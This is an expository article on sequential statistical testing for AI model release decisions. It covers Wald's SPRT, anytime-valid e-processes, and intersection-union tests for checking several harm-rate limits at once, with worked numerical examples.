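# Sequential statistical tests for releasing an AI model that must meet several risk limits

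## How a sequential test works with one failure rate

A sequential test is a statistical test in which the tester examines items one at a time and stops as soon as there is enough evidence to decide. In an ordinary test, the tester fixes the number of items beforehand and decides only after examining them all. The best-known sequential test is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s for quality control, where an inspector wants to accept or reject a batch of goods without checking more pieces than necessary. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

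AI developers have a similar inspection problem. Before release, they run a model on large sets of test cases, and every case takes computing time and often human grading. The release decision usually depends on several kinds of harm, each with its own limit, whereas the SPRT compares two values of a single number. This section starts with one kind of harm because that is the easiest case.

A developer might test a model on one risk dimension, such as compliance with requests for malware. A risk dimension is one kind of failure with its own score and its own limit. An item is one test case, in this example a prompt with the model's response, and a grader marks it clean or failed. The failure rate is the share of items the model would fail in the long run. The developer sets the limit at 5%, counts the model as unsafe at or above that rate, and treats 1% as acceptable.

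The null hypothesis, which the evidence has to overturn, is that the failure rate is 5%. The alternative hypothesis is that it is 1%. Both are simple hypotheses because each fixes the rate exactly; "5% or more" would be a composite hypothesis because it allows a range. Releasing an unsafe model is a false release, and failing to release a model at the acceptable level is a false block. The developer wants the probability of a false release, α, to be at most 5% and the probability of a false block, β, to be at most 10%. The rates between 1% and 5% form the indifference zone, where neither error bound applies.

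### Why repeated looks at a p-value go wrong

Such a decision is usually based on the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as favourable as the one observed. If a model has no failures in 59 items, the p-value against a 5% failure rate is 0.95 to the power 59, or 4.8%. That is a sound basis for release if the developer chose the number of items in advance. The same is true of at most one failure in 93 items, at most two in 124, or at most three in 153. Each of these rules, used alone, keeps the probability of false release under 5%.

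Now suppose the developer checks at all four points and releases the model the first time it passes. A model with a true rate of 5% has four chances to pass by luck, so its probability of release is 10.6%. More checks would raise that probability further. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice back to the 1940s. The statistician Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The warnings had little effect. The paper cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

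### Building the test

Wald's remedy replaces the p-value with the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observed results under the alternative, divided by their probability under the null. For a clean item the ratio is 0.99/0.95, and for a failure it is 0.01/0.05. Ratios from independent items multiply, so their logarithms add. The amount by which one item changes the logarithm is its likelihood update. With evidence for safety counted as positive, the two updates are

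$$\text{clean: } \ln\frac{0.99}{0.95} = +0.041, \qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.01}{0.05} = -1.609.$$

The running total starts at zero. The developer releases the model when the total reaches an upper boundary, blocks it when the total reaches a lower one, and otherwise draws another item.

Where should the boundaries sit? Suppose release requires a likelihood ratio of at least B. Every run of results that ends in release is then at least B times as probable at 1% as at 5%. Adding up all such runs gives 1 − β ≥ Bα, and the same reasoning for block, at a ratio of A or less, gives β ≤ A(1 − α). Wald treated both inequalities as equalities and solved them:

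$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.05} = 2.89, \qquad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = \ln\frac{0.10}{0.95} = -2.25.$$

Dividing 2.89 by 0.041 gives 70.1, so 71 clean items in a row are enough for release. One failure subtracts as much as 39 clean items add. One failure alone cannot block the model, because −1.609 is above the lower boundary, but two can if they come early.

| Failures so far | Clean items needed for release | Block if clean items number at most |
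|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | – |
| 1 | 110 | – |
| 2 | 149 | 23 |
| 3 | 188 | 62 |

The developer can write this table out before testing starts, and nobody needs to compute a logarithm during the run.

### How long it takes, and what Wald and Wolfowitz proved

The average length of a run follows from Wald's identity, by which the expected total when the test stops equals the expected number of items times the expected update per item. At a true rate of 1%, the expected update is 0.99 × 0.041 − 0.01 × 1.609, or 0.0247. The total ends near 2.89 in 90% of runs and near −2.25 in the other 10%, so the expected final total is 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.0247 gives an average of about 96 items. At a true rate of 5%, the expected update is −0.0413 and the expected final total is −1.99, so the average run takes about 48 items.

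The smallest fixed test that meets both error bounds needs 153 items and allows three failures. A 124-item test that allows two failures would block 12.8% of models with a 1% failure rate, which is too many. A sensible developer would stop the fixed test at the fourth failure, which reduces its average length to about 79 items when the failure rate is 5%, but the SPRT is still shorter.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of a given SPRT needs at least as many items on average, under both the null and the alternative. For a release decision, it matters that the theorem concerns two simple hypotheses, here failure rates of exactly 5% and exactly 1%, and that it compares tests by the SPRT's actual error probabilities, which may differ from the ones its designer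 aimed at.

They differ because Wald's equalities hold only if the total lands exactly on a boundary, and in practice it jumps past, which is called overshoot. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that the approximate boundaries therefore guarantee neither error bound, though two R packages have used them. The probability of false release is still below α/(1 − β), the probability of false block is below β/(1 − α), and their sum is below α + β. In the example, these upper bounds are 5.6%, 10.5% and 15%.

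With only two possible updates one can go further and count the possible paths exactly:

| | Wald's approximation | Exact count | Fixed test of 153 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released at a true rate of 5% | 5% | 5.03% | 4.9% |
| Blocked at a true rate of 1% | 10% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Released at a true rate of 2.5% | 44% | 49% | 47% |
| Average items at 1% | 96 | 105 | 153 |
| Average items at 2.5% | 98 | 124 | 153 |
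| Average items at 5% | 48 | 62 | 153 |

With the textbook boundaries, the false release rate is slightly above its 5% bound, while the test blocks fewer good models than the developer was prepared to block. This happens because a clean item can carry the total past the upper boundary by at most 0.041, but a failure can carry it past the lower one by as much as 1.6. The test is also considerably longer on average, at 62 items instead of 48 when the failure rate is 5%. The exact error rates happen to be close to those of the fixed test, so the lengths of the two tests can be compared fairly. The sequential test saves about 31% of the items at the acceptable level and 60% at the limit.

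### The weak spot between the two rates

At a true failure rate of 2.5%, the expected update is almost exactly zero. The total therefore has almost no drift, and which boundary it reaches first depends almost entirely on their distances from the start, 2.25 down and 2.89 up. These distances give a release probability of 2.25/(2.25 + 2.89), or 44%. An exact calculation that includes overshoot gives 49%, so a model that fails two and a half times as often as the developer considers acceptable is released about half the time.

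This happens because the error bounds apply only at failure rates of 1% and 5%, not between them. It isn't specific to sequential testing, since the fixed test releases such a model 47% of the time. If 2.5% is too high for release, the limit has to be 2.5%, which requires many more items. With an acceptable level of 1% and the same error bounds, the test then needs at least 190 clean items, and by Wald's approximation about 400 items on average for a good model, instead of 96.

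The optimality theorem does not cover these intermediate rates either. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the average length at some of them may exceed that of the matching fixed test. In this example, at a rate of 2.5%, the sequential test averages 124 items and the fixed test uses 153. Developers concerned about long runs at intermediate rates can use a variant by the statistician Gary Lorden, which adds a third rate between the other two and runs two one-sided tests, each comparing the third rate with one of the original two. This reduces the largest average length, but the verdict on a model with a 2.5% failure rate is still close to a coin toss.

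### Stopping at any time

Wald's rule fixes both boundaries in advance, and its guarantee depends on the developer keeping to them. In practice, the plan can change because the budget runs out or a manager asks for another thousand items. Newer statistical methods offer a guarantee that still holds after such changes.

Its central object is the test supermartingale: a nonnegative running score that starts at 1 and whose expected value after the next item, given everything so far, is never above its present value, whichever distribution in the null hypothesis is the true one. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null at odds that are fair or worse. The likelihood ratio in the example is such a score. At a true failure rate p, one item multiplies it on average by

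$$(1-p)\,\frac{0.99}{0.95} + p\,\frac{0.01}{0.05} \approx 1.042 - 0.842\,p,$$

which is exactly 1 when p is 5% and less than 1 for anything higher. The score therefore works against the whole composite null of "5% or more", with no extra machinery. It does not even need independent items, as long as the probability of failure on each item, given the earlier ones, is at least 5% under the null; how the developer chooses the items can affect that.

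Under Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, the probability that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the null is true. This holds because a gambler who starts with 1 and plays without an edge cannot have more than 1 on average, no matter when he stops. If he reached 20 with probability above 1/20, he could stop there and average more than 1.

For α = 5% the developer thus releases when the likelihood ratio reaches 20. Its logarithm is then 3.00 instead of 2.89, and release takes 73 clean items instead of 71. The false-release bound then holds exactly, however often anyone checks the results and whatever the reason for stopping early. By the same argument, the chance of blocking a good model is at most β, or 0.10, if the developer blocks only when the ratio falls to β. Two failures then block the model with at most 22 clean items instead of 23. Fischer and Ramdas call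 this pair of boundaries Wald's conservative SPRT. The difference is so small that there is little reason to use the approximate boundaries here.

A developer may also drop the lower boundary and stop only for release. This test never blocks a model, so a bad one stays under test until the developer ends the test. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the test's average length under the alternative is approximately the logarithm of the threshold divided by the expected update. In the example, that is 3.00/0.0247, or about 121 items for a model with a 1% failure rate.

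Some null hypotheses are so broad that no useful test supermartingale exists for them. A more general tool for these is the e-process, a nonnegative running score whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null, no matter when one stops. In the gambling picture, a separate game is played against each distribution in the null, all on the same data, and the e-process never exceeds the lowest wealth among these games. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not test supermartingales. Ville's inequality applies to both. Polson and colleagues use the name e-process only for supermartingales, whereas Ramdas and colleagues use it in the wider sense.

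Two methods recover some of the efficiency lost by using the threshold of 1/α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives a lower threshold for a developer who commits to a maximum number of items. The developer can still stop earlier, but continuing past the maximum may lose control of the error. Fischer and Ramdas instead increase the score at each step by as much as the chance of overshoot permits. This saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the observations in simulations with bell-curve data, but the gain was small for yes-or-no data in a test built for election audits. The gain would also be small here on the release side, because the overshoot is never more than one clean item's update.

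### Precise estimates and justified decisions

All of these rules stop testing when the evidence supports a decision, whereas much current work on more efficient model evaluation stops when an estimate has become precise. Either can happen well before the other. A model that fails two of its first ten items meets the SPRT's condition for blocking release, although an ordinary 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 2.5% to 56%. Conversely, an estimate of 4% with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points may be precise enough for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether the model's failure rate is above or below a 5% limit.

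*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) offers rules of both kinds. The team tests in batches and checks the results after each one, using a stricter critical value at every look to keep the overall error at α. The number of looks must be fixed beforehand. On records of 206 vision-language models from a public leaderboard, stopping once the 95% confidence interval narrowed to ±2.5 points cut the evaluation by 80%. Stopping at ±2 points took about 30% of the samples, and stopping at ±1.5 points took about half.

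Their threshold-crossing rule is the more relevant option for release decisions. It stops testing once a score is confidently above or below a set value. When they discarded models scoring under 60 points and measured the rest to within ±2 points, they used 30% of the full sample budget, compared with 50% without the cut-off. Their method assumes that the test statistic is roughly normally distributed. This assumption suits average scores on large benchmarks better than rare failures, because at a failure rate of 1%, the 600 items they collect before first checking the results would contain six failures on average.

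*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) bases the decision to stop testing only on precision. Pilditch's software for the UK AI Security Institute, optstop, maintains a Bayesian credible interval for each score. This is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, 97% by default, given the data and some starting assumptions. In nine validation settings, most with 2,000 planned trials, optstop stopped when the interval was less than 5 points wide. This removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

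These are large savings for anyone estimating a model's performance. In the release example, though, a test with the same setting could end with an interval from 0.8% to 5.3%, which includes both the acceptable level and the limit. Pilditch distinguishes his rule from rules that decide between hypotheses, and he makes it more cautious for rare events. When estimated performance falls below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings was low enough to trigger this, so he checked it separately. The adjustment applies only at the low end of the scale, so a developer who scores a clean response as 1 and a failure as 0 would not benefit from it.

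A credible interval also does not bound false release. Pilditch relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion does not depend on why data collection stopped. This principle holds for the posterior distribution, but it does not limit how often a procedure would pass a model whose failure rate is 5%. In his simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time when items varied moderately in difficulty. He presents the method as guaranteeing the interval's width, so a developer who has promised to keep false release under 5% needs a different guarantee.

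## Stating several risk limits as one pass condition

A developer who tests a model for three kinds of harm has three failure rates to judge. Before testing starts, someone has to decide which combinations of rates are good enough for release, and that rule is the pass condition. Setting it requires a judgment about risk that can't be derived from statistics, but the condition determines which statistical test is valid.

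Suppose a grader scores every response for three risks: help with malware, leaks of personal data, and dangerous medical advice. For each risk, the limit is 5% and the acceptable level is 1%, as before.

### Four rules on the same numbers

The simplest pass condition is that every failure rate is below its limit. The developer could instead average the three rates, perhaps weighting them by severity, and set a limit for the average. A third option is to limit the any-failure rate, the share of items on which the model fails in at least one dimension. The developer could also compare the new model with the one already in use, and release the new model if at least one rate is better and none is worse.

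The table applies these rules to three models whose true rates are known. Rates are listed in the order malware, leaks, medical advice. The model already in use has rates of 9%, 1% and 1%. Models B and C never fail in more than one of these ways on the same item.

| Pass condition | Model A: 8%, 0.5%, 0.5% | Model B: 2%, 2%, 2% | Model C: 1%, 1%, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate below 5% | Block | Release | Release |
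| Average below 5% | Release (3%) | Release (2%) | Release (1%) |
| Any-failure rate below 5% | Block (8% to 9%) | Block (6%) | Release (3%) |
| One improvement, no deterioration | Release | Block | Release |

Averaging lets model A pass even though it helps with malware well above the permitted rate. More testing would not prevent this, because the true average is 3% and a longer test only makes release more certain. Giving malware more weight can help, but it would need 60% of the total weight for the average to reach 5%.

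The any-failure rule blocks model B, whose rates are all less than half the limit. Its any-failure rate would be 5.9% if its failures were independent, but only 2%, low enough to pass, if they always fell on the same items. The rule suits a developer who cares about the total share of bad responses. It also gives each item a single yes-or-no result, so the one-rate test still works. But the any-failure rate can rise whenever the developer starts scoring another kind of harm, even if the model has not changed.

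With the same 5% limit, these three rules differ only in strictness. A model that passes the any-failure rule meets every limit, because the any-failure rate is at least as high as the highest single rate. A model that meets every limit also passes the averaging rule, since an average cannot exceed the highest rate.

The improvement rule does not fit into this order because it depends on the predecessor. Model A passes because its 8% rate is lower than the predecessor's 9%. Model B fails because two of its rates rose from 1% to 2%, even though it is at least as safe as Model A by the other three standards.

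### The shape of the unsafe region

The difference is easiest to see in two dimensions. On a graph with the malware rate on the horizontal axis and the leak rate on the vertical axis, both from 0% to 100%, each possible model is a point. The models that meet both limits fill a small square in the lower left corner, 5 percentage points on each side. If the limits were unequal, this region would be a rectangle.

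Every point outside the safe square is unsafe. These points form two overlapping strips, one where the malware rate is 5% or more and one where the leak rate is 5% or more. Together the strips form an L, rotated by half a turn, around the square.

Averaging replaces the square with a triangle whose sloping edge runs from 10% on one axis to 10% on the other. This triangle contains the whole square plus two wedges of models that exceed one limit but fall at least as far below the other. If failures never coincide, the any-failure rule gives a triangle inside the square, with its sloping edge running from 5% on one axis to 5% on the other.

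Models at or below the acceptable level in both dimensions fill a much smaller square, with sides of 1 percentage point. The indifference zone lies between the two squares. A model with a leak rate of 0.5% and a malware rate of 3% is in that zone, so a single rate above the acceptable level is enough to lose the assurance against a false block.

### Which region becomes the null hypothesis

The choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof, because the null is kept unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, and α limits only the probability of rejecting it wrongly.

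In a 20-item test of one dimension, even zero failures do not justify release if the null is "unsafe", because a model with a 5% failure rate passes all 20 items 36% of the time. If the null is "safe", the developer blocks the model only when it fails at least four items. Three failures are not enough, because a model with a 5% failure rate has three or more 7.5% of the time. A model with an 8% failure rate would then pass 93% of the time. With this null, a smaller test would be easier to pass.

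In *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses*, Lehmann (1952) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, there is no unbiased test of the null hypothesis that each of several parameters is within its limit. An unbiased test is at least as likely to reject the null when it is false as when it is true. Under these conditions, any test of this null would therefore flag some unsafe models less often than some safe ones.

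A developer who has promised to keep the probability of false release under 5% needs to make the unsafe region the null hypothesis, because α then limits the probability of that error. The null hypothesis is "at least one failure rate is at or above its limit", which is the union of the strips in the picture.

### Passing every test

Berger's *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980) addressed this problem for upholstery fabric. The industry standard he cited had nine requirements, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, resistance to 15,000 cycles of abrasion, and a flammability test. Testing each requirement alone is easy, but a realistic joint model of all nine measurements would be very hard to build, since some are counts, others are continuous, and several are probably correlated. Berger proposed running each test separately at level α and accepting the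 fabric only if it passes every test, a procedure now called the intersection-union test.

It looks as though nine chances of error should require a correction, but they do not. Suppose a model violates the limit in dimension k. Releasing it requires passing every test, including test k, so

$$P(\text{release}) \le P(\text{pass test } k) \le \alpha.$$

The argument holds whether or not the dimensions are independent, and it applies to both fixed and sequential tests. If the model violates several limits, k can be any one of them.

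Berger also showed that, for one-sided limits like these, the worst-case chance of a wrong pass reaches α when one parameter just fails its standard and all the others are very good. If the developer runs the fixed test from the one-rate example (153 items, at most three failures) in all three dimensions, a model with failure rates of 5%, 0% and 0% passes 4.9% of the time. With independent failures, a model with rates of 5%, 1% and 1% passes 4.3% of the time, and one with 5% in every dimension passes about once in 8,300 attempts.

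The test is therefore very strict near the corner of the safe square. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) describes this as the method's downside, because with two independent tests and both nulls true, the probability of error is only α². The test is also strict with models just inside the limits. A model with a rate of 4.9% in each dimension is safe, yet it passes about once in 6,000 attempts, far less often than the unsafe model with rates of 5%, 0% and 0%. This test is also biased by Lehmann's definition, but against release.

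Berger used another theorem in Lehmann's paper to show that, under somewhat stronger conditions, no other monotone test with the same α has a lower probability of false block. In a monotone test, a better result in any dimension never turns a pass into a fail. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, later constructed a more powerful test for normally distributed data without raising the error rate. Where both results apply, the more powerful test cannot be monotone. A developer using such a test could block a model because it had done slightly better on leaks, which would be hard to defend.

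*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) also states that the individual tests' α needs no reduction here, and that researchers may even increase it to offset the method's low power. Increasing α is unsafe for a release decision. If each test used an α of 10%, a model with one rate at its limit and two near zero could pass almost 10% of the time. This profile is realistic for a model with a single weak spot.

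### When one success is enough

The familiar correction of dividing α by the number of tests belongs to a different rule, now called the union-intersection test, which Roy (1953) introduced in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction*. Its null hypothesis is that all the individual nulls are true, and the tester rejects it if any single test rejects. Each additional test therefore raises the chance of a false rejection, which reaches 14.3% with three independent tests at 5% each. *Multiple testing* (2026) sets out the usual remedy, which is to reject only if the smallest p-value is at most α divided by the number of tests.

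If this method were applied to the three limits, a rejection would show only that the model meets at least one of them, which does not justify release. The method is right for a claim such as "the new model is better at something".

A developer who confuses the two methods might divide α by three under the all-limits rule, which would hold each test to 1.67%. With the threshold of 1/α from the one-rate example, a model would then need 100 clean items in a row in each dimension instead of 73. The bound on false release holds without this extra testing.

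### Spotify's rule for product changes

Some release decisions combine both methods. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a change to its app. Spotify runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. It measures success metrics, which the change should improve, and guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen by more than a set margin. In one of the paper's examples, a change is meant to increase the time people spend on music, and podcast listening is the guardrail.

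The basic rule is to release the change if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail is significantly within its margin. A false positive on any one of the S success metrics would meet the first condition, so each is tested at level α/S. The guardrails all have to pass, so each is tested at the full α.

The guardrails do need a correction for false negatives. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide β by the number of guardrails plus one, where the extra one covers the success metrics as a group. If there are risk limits but no success metrics, the divisor is the number of limits. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls such corrections "surprisingly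 absent" from the literature on online experiments.

The full rule also requires that no metric show a significant deterioration and that no check on the experiment's quality fail. Schultzberg and colleagues tested the rule by simulating experiments with five success metrics, five guardrails, two extra deterioration metrics and two quality checks. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 20%, and ran each setting 100,000 times. They compared their design with one that made no correction and one that divided α among all the tests but did not adjust β.

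| How often the rule releases the change | No correction | Only α divided | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change works, all metrics independent | 25.5% | 32.3% | 85.9% |
| Change works, all metrics strongly correlated | 61.8% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| Change has no effect, all metrics independent | 4.7% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Change has no effect, only the guardrails correlated | 11.3% | 3.6% | 4.5% |

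Without corrections, the rule releases only about a quarter of the good changes when the metrics are independent. Its false-positive rate is an acceptable 4.7% only because the weak guardrail tests stopped most of the 22.7% of runs in which at least one success metric wrongly showed an improvement. When the guardrails are correlated, they pass together more often, and the false-positive rate rises to 11.3%. The full correction keeps both error rates within their targets in every setting, but it requires a larger experiment. Raising the chance of passing one guardrail from 80% to the nearly 97% used here takes about twice as many observations, by the usual normal approximation.

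The proof also applies to AI release decisions, but two features of Spotify's rule do not suit them well. First, its margins are relative to the current product. If a developer allowed each new model to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, five releases that each added 0.8 points would take a failure rate from 1% to 5%. An absolute limit prevents this drift. Second, the deterioration tests wrongly place the burden of proof on showing harm, and a small experiment rarely finds a significant deterioration. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find one is no evidence that a metric is unharmed. They chose these tests for convenience, because the tests require no margin.

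### Choosing the limit and the acceptable level

Each limit should reflect the harm, which depends on how bad one failure is, how often people will make such requests, and what other safeguards stand between a response and its consequences. The limits can differ, so a developer might tolerate a 5% failure rate for careless medical phrasing but only 0.5% for working malware. The acceptable level is a failure rate at which the developer would not want to block the model, so a good model must be able to reach it.

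The gap between the limit and the acceptable level determines how many items the test needs. With a limit of 0.5% and an acceptable level of 0.1%, the ratio is the same as in the running example, but the test needs at least 747 clean items instead of 73. By Wald's approximation, a good model takes about 990 items on average instead of 96. A developer who cannot test that many may be tempted to raise the limit, or to drop the dimension from the formal rule and look at it informally. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to include guardrail metrics that need large samples. They argue that if those metrics still influence the decision, leaving them out only means managing the risk poorly.

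They also warn that experimenters choose their own margins and may make them unnecessarily wide. The same applies to risk limits, so the developer should fix them before seeing any results. A developer who raises the malware limit from 5% to 6% after a disappointing run has changed the null hypothesis to fit the data, and α no longer limits the probability of a false rejection.

How risks are divided into dimensions matters as much as the limits themselves, because each failure rate is already an average over different items. Suppose half the malware items concern ransomware, with a failure rate of 8%, and half concern keyloggers, with a rate of 0.5%. The combined rate is 4.25%, and the model meets its limit. If the two were separate dimensions, the ransomware rate would block the model. A developer who rejects averaging across dimensions therefore also has to consider whether any one dimension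 combines harms that should have separate limits.

### The case for trade-offs

Fixed limits can give results that look perverse. A model with failure rates of 4.9% in all three dimensions meets the pass condition, while a model with rates of 5.1%, 0.1% and 0.1% does not, although it fails far less often overall. If the developer could put every harm on a common scale, a weighted sum of the rates would measure the expected harm, and the second model would be the better one to release.

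Technology companies use a version of this idea called the overall evaluation criterion, a single metric that combines several outcomes. Schultzberg and colleagues object that designing one takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that experimenters then struggle to interpret the results. Stronger objections apply to risk limits. The people harmed by malware are not the ones who benefit from fewer privacy leaks, so a gain in one dimension does not compensate anybody for a loss in the other. Attackers also look for the dimension where the model does worst, and an average hides how badly it does there.

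Still, the objection is reasonable when a model narrowly misses one limit and does very well on the others. The developer can allow for such cases while keeping a limit on each rate, for example by requiring every rate to be below 6% and the average to be below 3%. The model with rates of 5.1%, 0.1% and 0.1% then passes, the one with 4.9% throughout fails, and model A still fails because of its 8% rate. The unsafe region is again a union, now of four parts, so the developer can run four tests at the full α and require the model to pass them all. The average needs a different test from the one in the one-rate example, because that test has likelihood updates for only two results and an item scored in three dimensions has more than two.

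## Whether each item has a well-defined likelihood update

In the test for one failure rate, every clean item adds 0.041 to the running total and every failure subtracts 1.609. With several limits, an item still has a fixed likelihood update if the developer compares one specific safe model with one specific unsafe model. But the pass condition separates a region of safe models from a region of unsafe ones, and an item has no single update when the developer compares regions. The developer can summarise a region by an average or by its best-fitting member, but then each item's update depends on the other items in the run.

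Suppose there are two risk dimensions, malware and leaks, and each item tests only one of them. Let (5%, 1%) stand for a model with a malware failure rate of 5% and a leak failure rate of 1%.

### Comparing two exact models

If the safe model is (1%, 1%) and the unsafe model is (5%, 1%), malware items have the same updates as in the one-rate test. Leak items have a likelihood ratio of 1 whatever the result, because both models fail them equally often, so they don't affect the test. If the unsafe model is (1%, 5%) instead, leak items have the one-rate updates and malware items have no effect.

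| Result | Against (5%, 1%) | Against (1%, 5%) | Against (5%, 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean malware item | +0.041 | 0 | +0.041 |
| Failed malware item | −1.609 | 0 | −1.609 |
| Clean leak item | 0 | +0.041 | +0.041 |
| Failed leak item | 0 | −1.609 | −1.609 |

Suppose the model passes all 80 malware items but fails three of 80 leak items. Against an unsafe model that fails 5% of malware items and 1% of leak items, the total log-likelihood ratio is 3.30, which is above the release threshold of 3.00. Against one that fails 1% of malware items and 5% of leak items, the total is −1.65, so the same 160 results are about five times as probable under the unsafe model as under the safe one.

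A developer who used only the comparison with (5%, 1%) would eventually release a model with rates of 1% and 5%, because its leak failures do not lower the total and its malware results keep raising it. Comparing with (5%, 5%) makes every failure count, but it also lets good results in one dimension offset bad results in another, and this problem grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose there are three dimensions with equal numbers of items, and the unsafe model is (5%, 5%, 5%). If the tested model's true rates are 5%, 1% and 1%, one item of each kind changes the total by −0.0413 + 0.0247 + 0.0247 on average, or about +0.008. The total drifts upwards, and without a lower boundary the test eventually releases this unsafe model.

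### Why one pair of models cannot stand for two regions

With a single failure rate, the comparison between 5% and 1% also covers "5% or more" against "1% or less". Chen (2012), in *Consecutive Sequential Probability Ratio Tests of Multiple Statistical Hypotheses*, extends this idea to any number of hypotheses that divide the values of one parameter into successive ranges. He puts an indifference zone around each dividing point and tests with the likelihood ratio between the zone's two ends. The likelihood must be unimodal, meaning that it rises to a single peak and then falls as the parameter increases. The error probability for each range is then largest at the end nearest the dividing point, so a limit on the error probability there holds for the whole range.

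This works because rates can be ordered by their distance from the safe range, with 8% further away than 5%. The models (5%, 1%) and (1%, 5%) have no such order, and neither can represent the other. The update for a leak failure is 0 against (5%, 1%), −1.609 against (1%, 5%) and −3.00 against (1%, 20%), although all three models are in the unsafe region.

### Averaging over unsafe models

Averaging over some of a region's members can turn it into a single hypothesis. An equal mixture of (5%, 1%) and (1%, 5%) assigns to any run of results the average of the two models' probabilities. The likelihood ratio between (1%, 1%) and this mixture is well defined, and its logarithm still changes by a definite amount at each item.

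That amount depends on the earlier items, however. By Bayes' rule, each result shifts the weight towards the unsafe model that predicted it better. If (5%, 1%) currently has weight w, the mixture's probability of failure on a malware item is 0.01 + 0.04w, so the update for a malware failure is

$$\ln\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.04\,w}.$$

For a malware failure on the first item, w is 1/2 and the update is −1.10. For a malware failure on the second item, w is 1/6 and the update is −0.51 if the first item was a leak failure. If the first was also a malware failure, w is 5/6 and the update is −1.47. The total does not depend on the order of the items; for example, one failure of each kind always lowers it by 1.61. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) describe a mixture this way, as a predictive distribution that is updated on earlier items before it assigns a probability to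 the next one.

The averaging weakens the bound on false release. Polson and colleagues point out that a ratio between two mixtures has an expected value of 1 if the data come from the mixture in the denominator, but not necessarily if they come from a particular member of a composite null. This matters because the developer is testing one particular model rather than one drawn at random from the mixture.

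Suppose the tested model is (5%, 1%) and the developer begins with a long series of leak items. The results make (1%, 5%) so implausible that its half of the mixture adds almost nothing to the denominator. From then on, the ratio is about twice the proper ratio, which has (5%, 1%) alone in the denominator, so it reaches 20 when the proper ratio is only 10. The developer can then release the model after 56 clean malware items instead of 73, and the probability of false release is almost 10%. According to Ramdas and colleagues, a mixture over safe models in the numerator does not cause this problem.

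### Refitting the models after each item

The developer could also use maximum likelihood, which represents the unsafe region by the unsafe model under which the results so far are most probable. This removes the need to choose weights, but that model changes during the run.

Consider a run with one failure in 60 malware items and none in 60 leak items. The unsafe model that fits best is (5%, 0%), because raising the malware rate to the limit contradicts the data less than raising the leak rate. If the next two items are leak failures, the best fit becomes (1.7%, 5%). With the safe model held at (1%, 1%), the change of fit also alters what the earlier items contribute:

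| Earlier result | Contribution before the two leak failures | Contribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean malware item | +0.041 | +0.007 |
| Failed malware item | −1.609 | −0.511 |
| Clean leak item | −0.010 | +0.041 |

The developer can compute the total at any time, but only by going back over all the results, because the total is no longer a sum of fixed updates.

Which side the developer refits determines whether such a score still limits false release. Refitting both sides makes the ratio too large, even in one dimension. If the safe rate is the best fit at or below 1% and the unsafe rate is the best fit at or above 5%, the ratio reaches 20 after 59 clean items, or after 112 clean items and one failure. A model with a true failure rate of 5% has a 4.85% chance of release by the first route and a further 0.94% chance by the second, which already totals 5.8% before counting runs with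 more failures.

Ramdas and colleagues show that refitting only the unsafe side is valid, because it can only lower the ratio. The safe side may also be fitted to the data, provided the developer fixes its prediction for each item before seeing that item's result. Polson and colleagues find the same distinction in data compression. Codes that predict each item from earlier ones give valid running scores, while normalised maximum-likelihood codes generally do not, because their normalising constant depends on the total number of items.

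### Why a supermartingale cannot show that every limit is met

In the one-rate test, the likelihood ratio is a test supermartingale under every failure rate of 5% or more, meaning that its expected growth is never positive at any item. With two limits, the developer would want a score with this property under every model that violates at least one limit. If each item tests one dimension, the only scores with this property are useless.

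To see why, suppose a developer has such a score, the model under test is (1%, 1%), and the next item concerns malware. The tested model and the unsafe model (1%, 5%) both fail this item with probability 1%, so the score's expected next value is the same under both. This expected value cannot exceed the score's present value under the unsafe model, so it cannot do so under the tested model either. The same argument applies to a leak item, with (5%, 1%) as the unsafe model.

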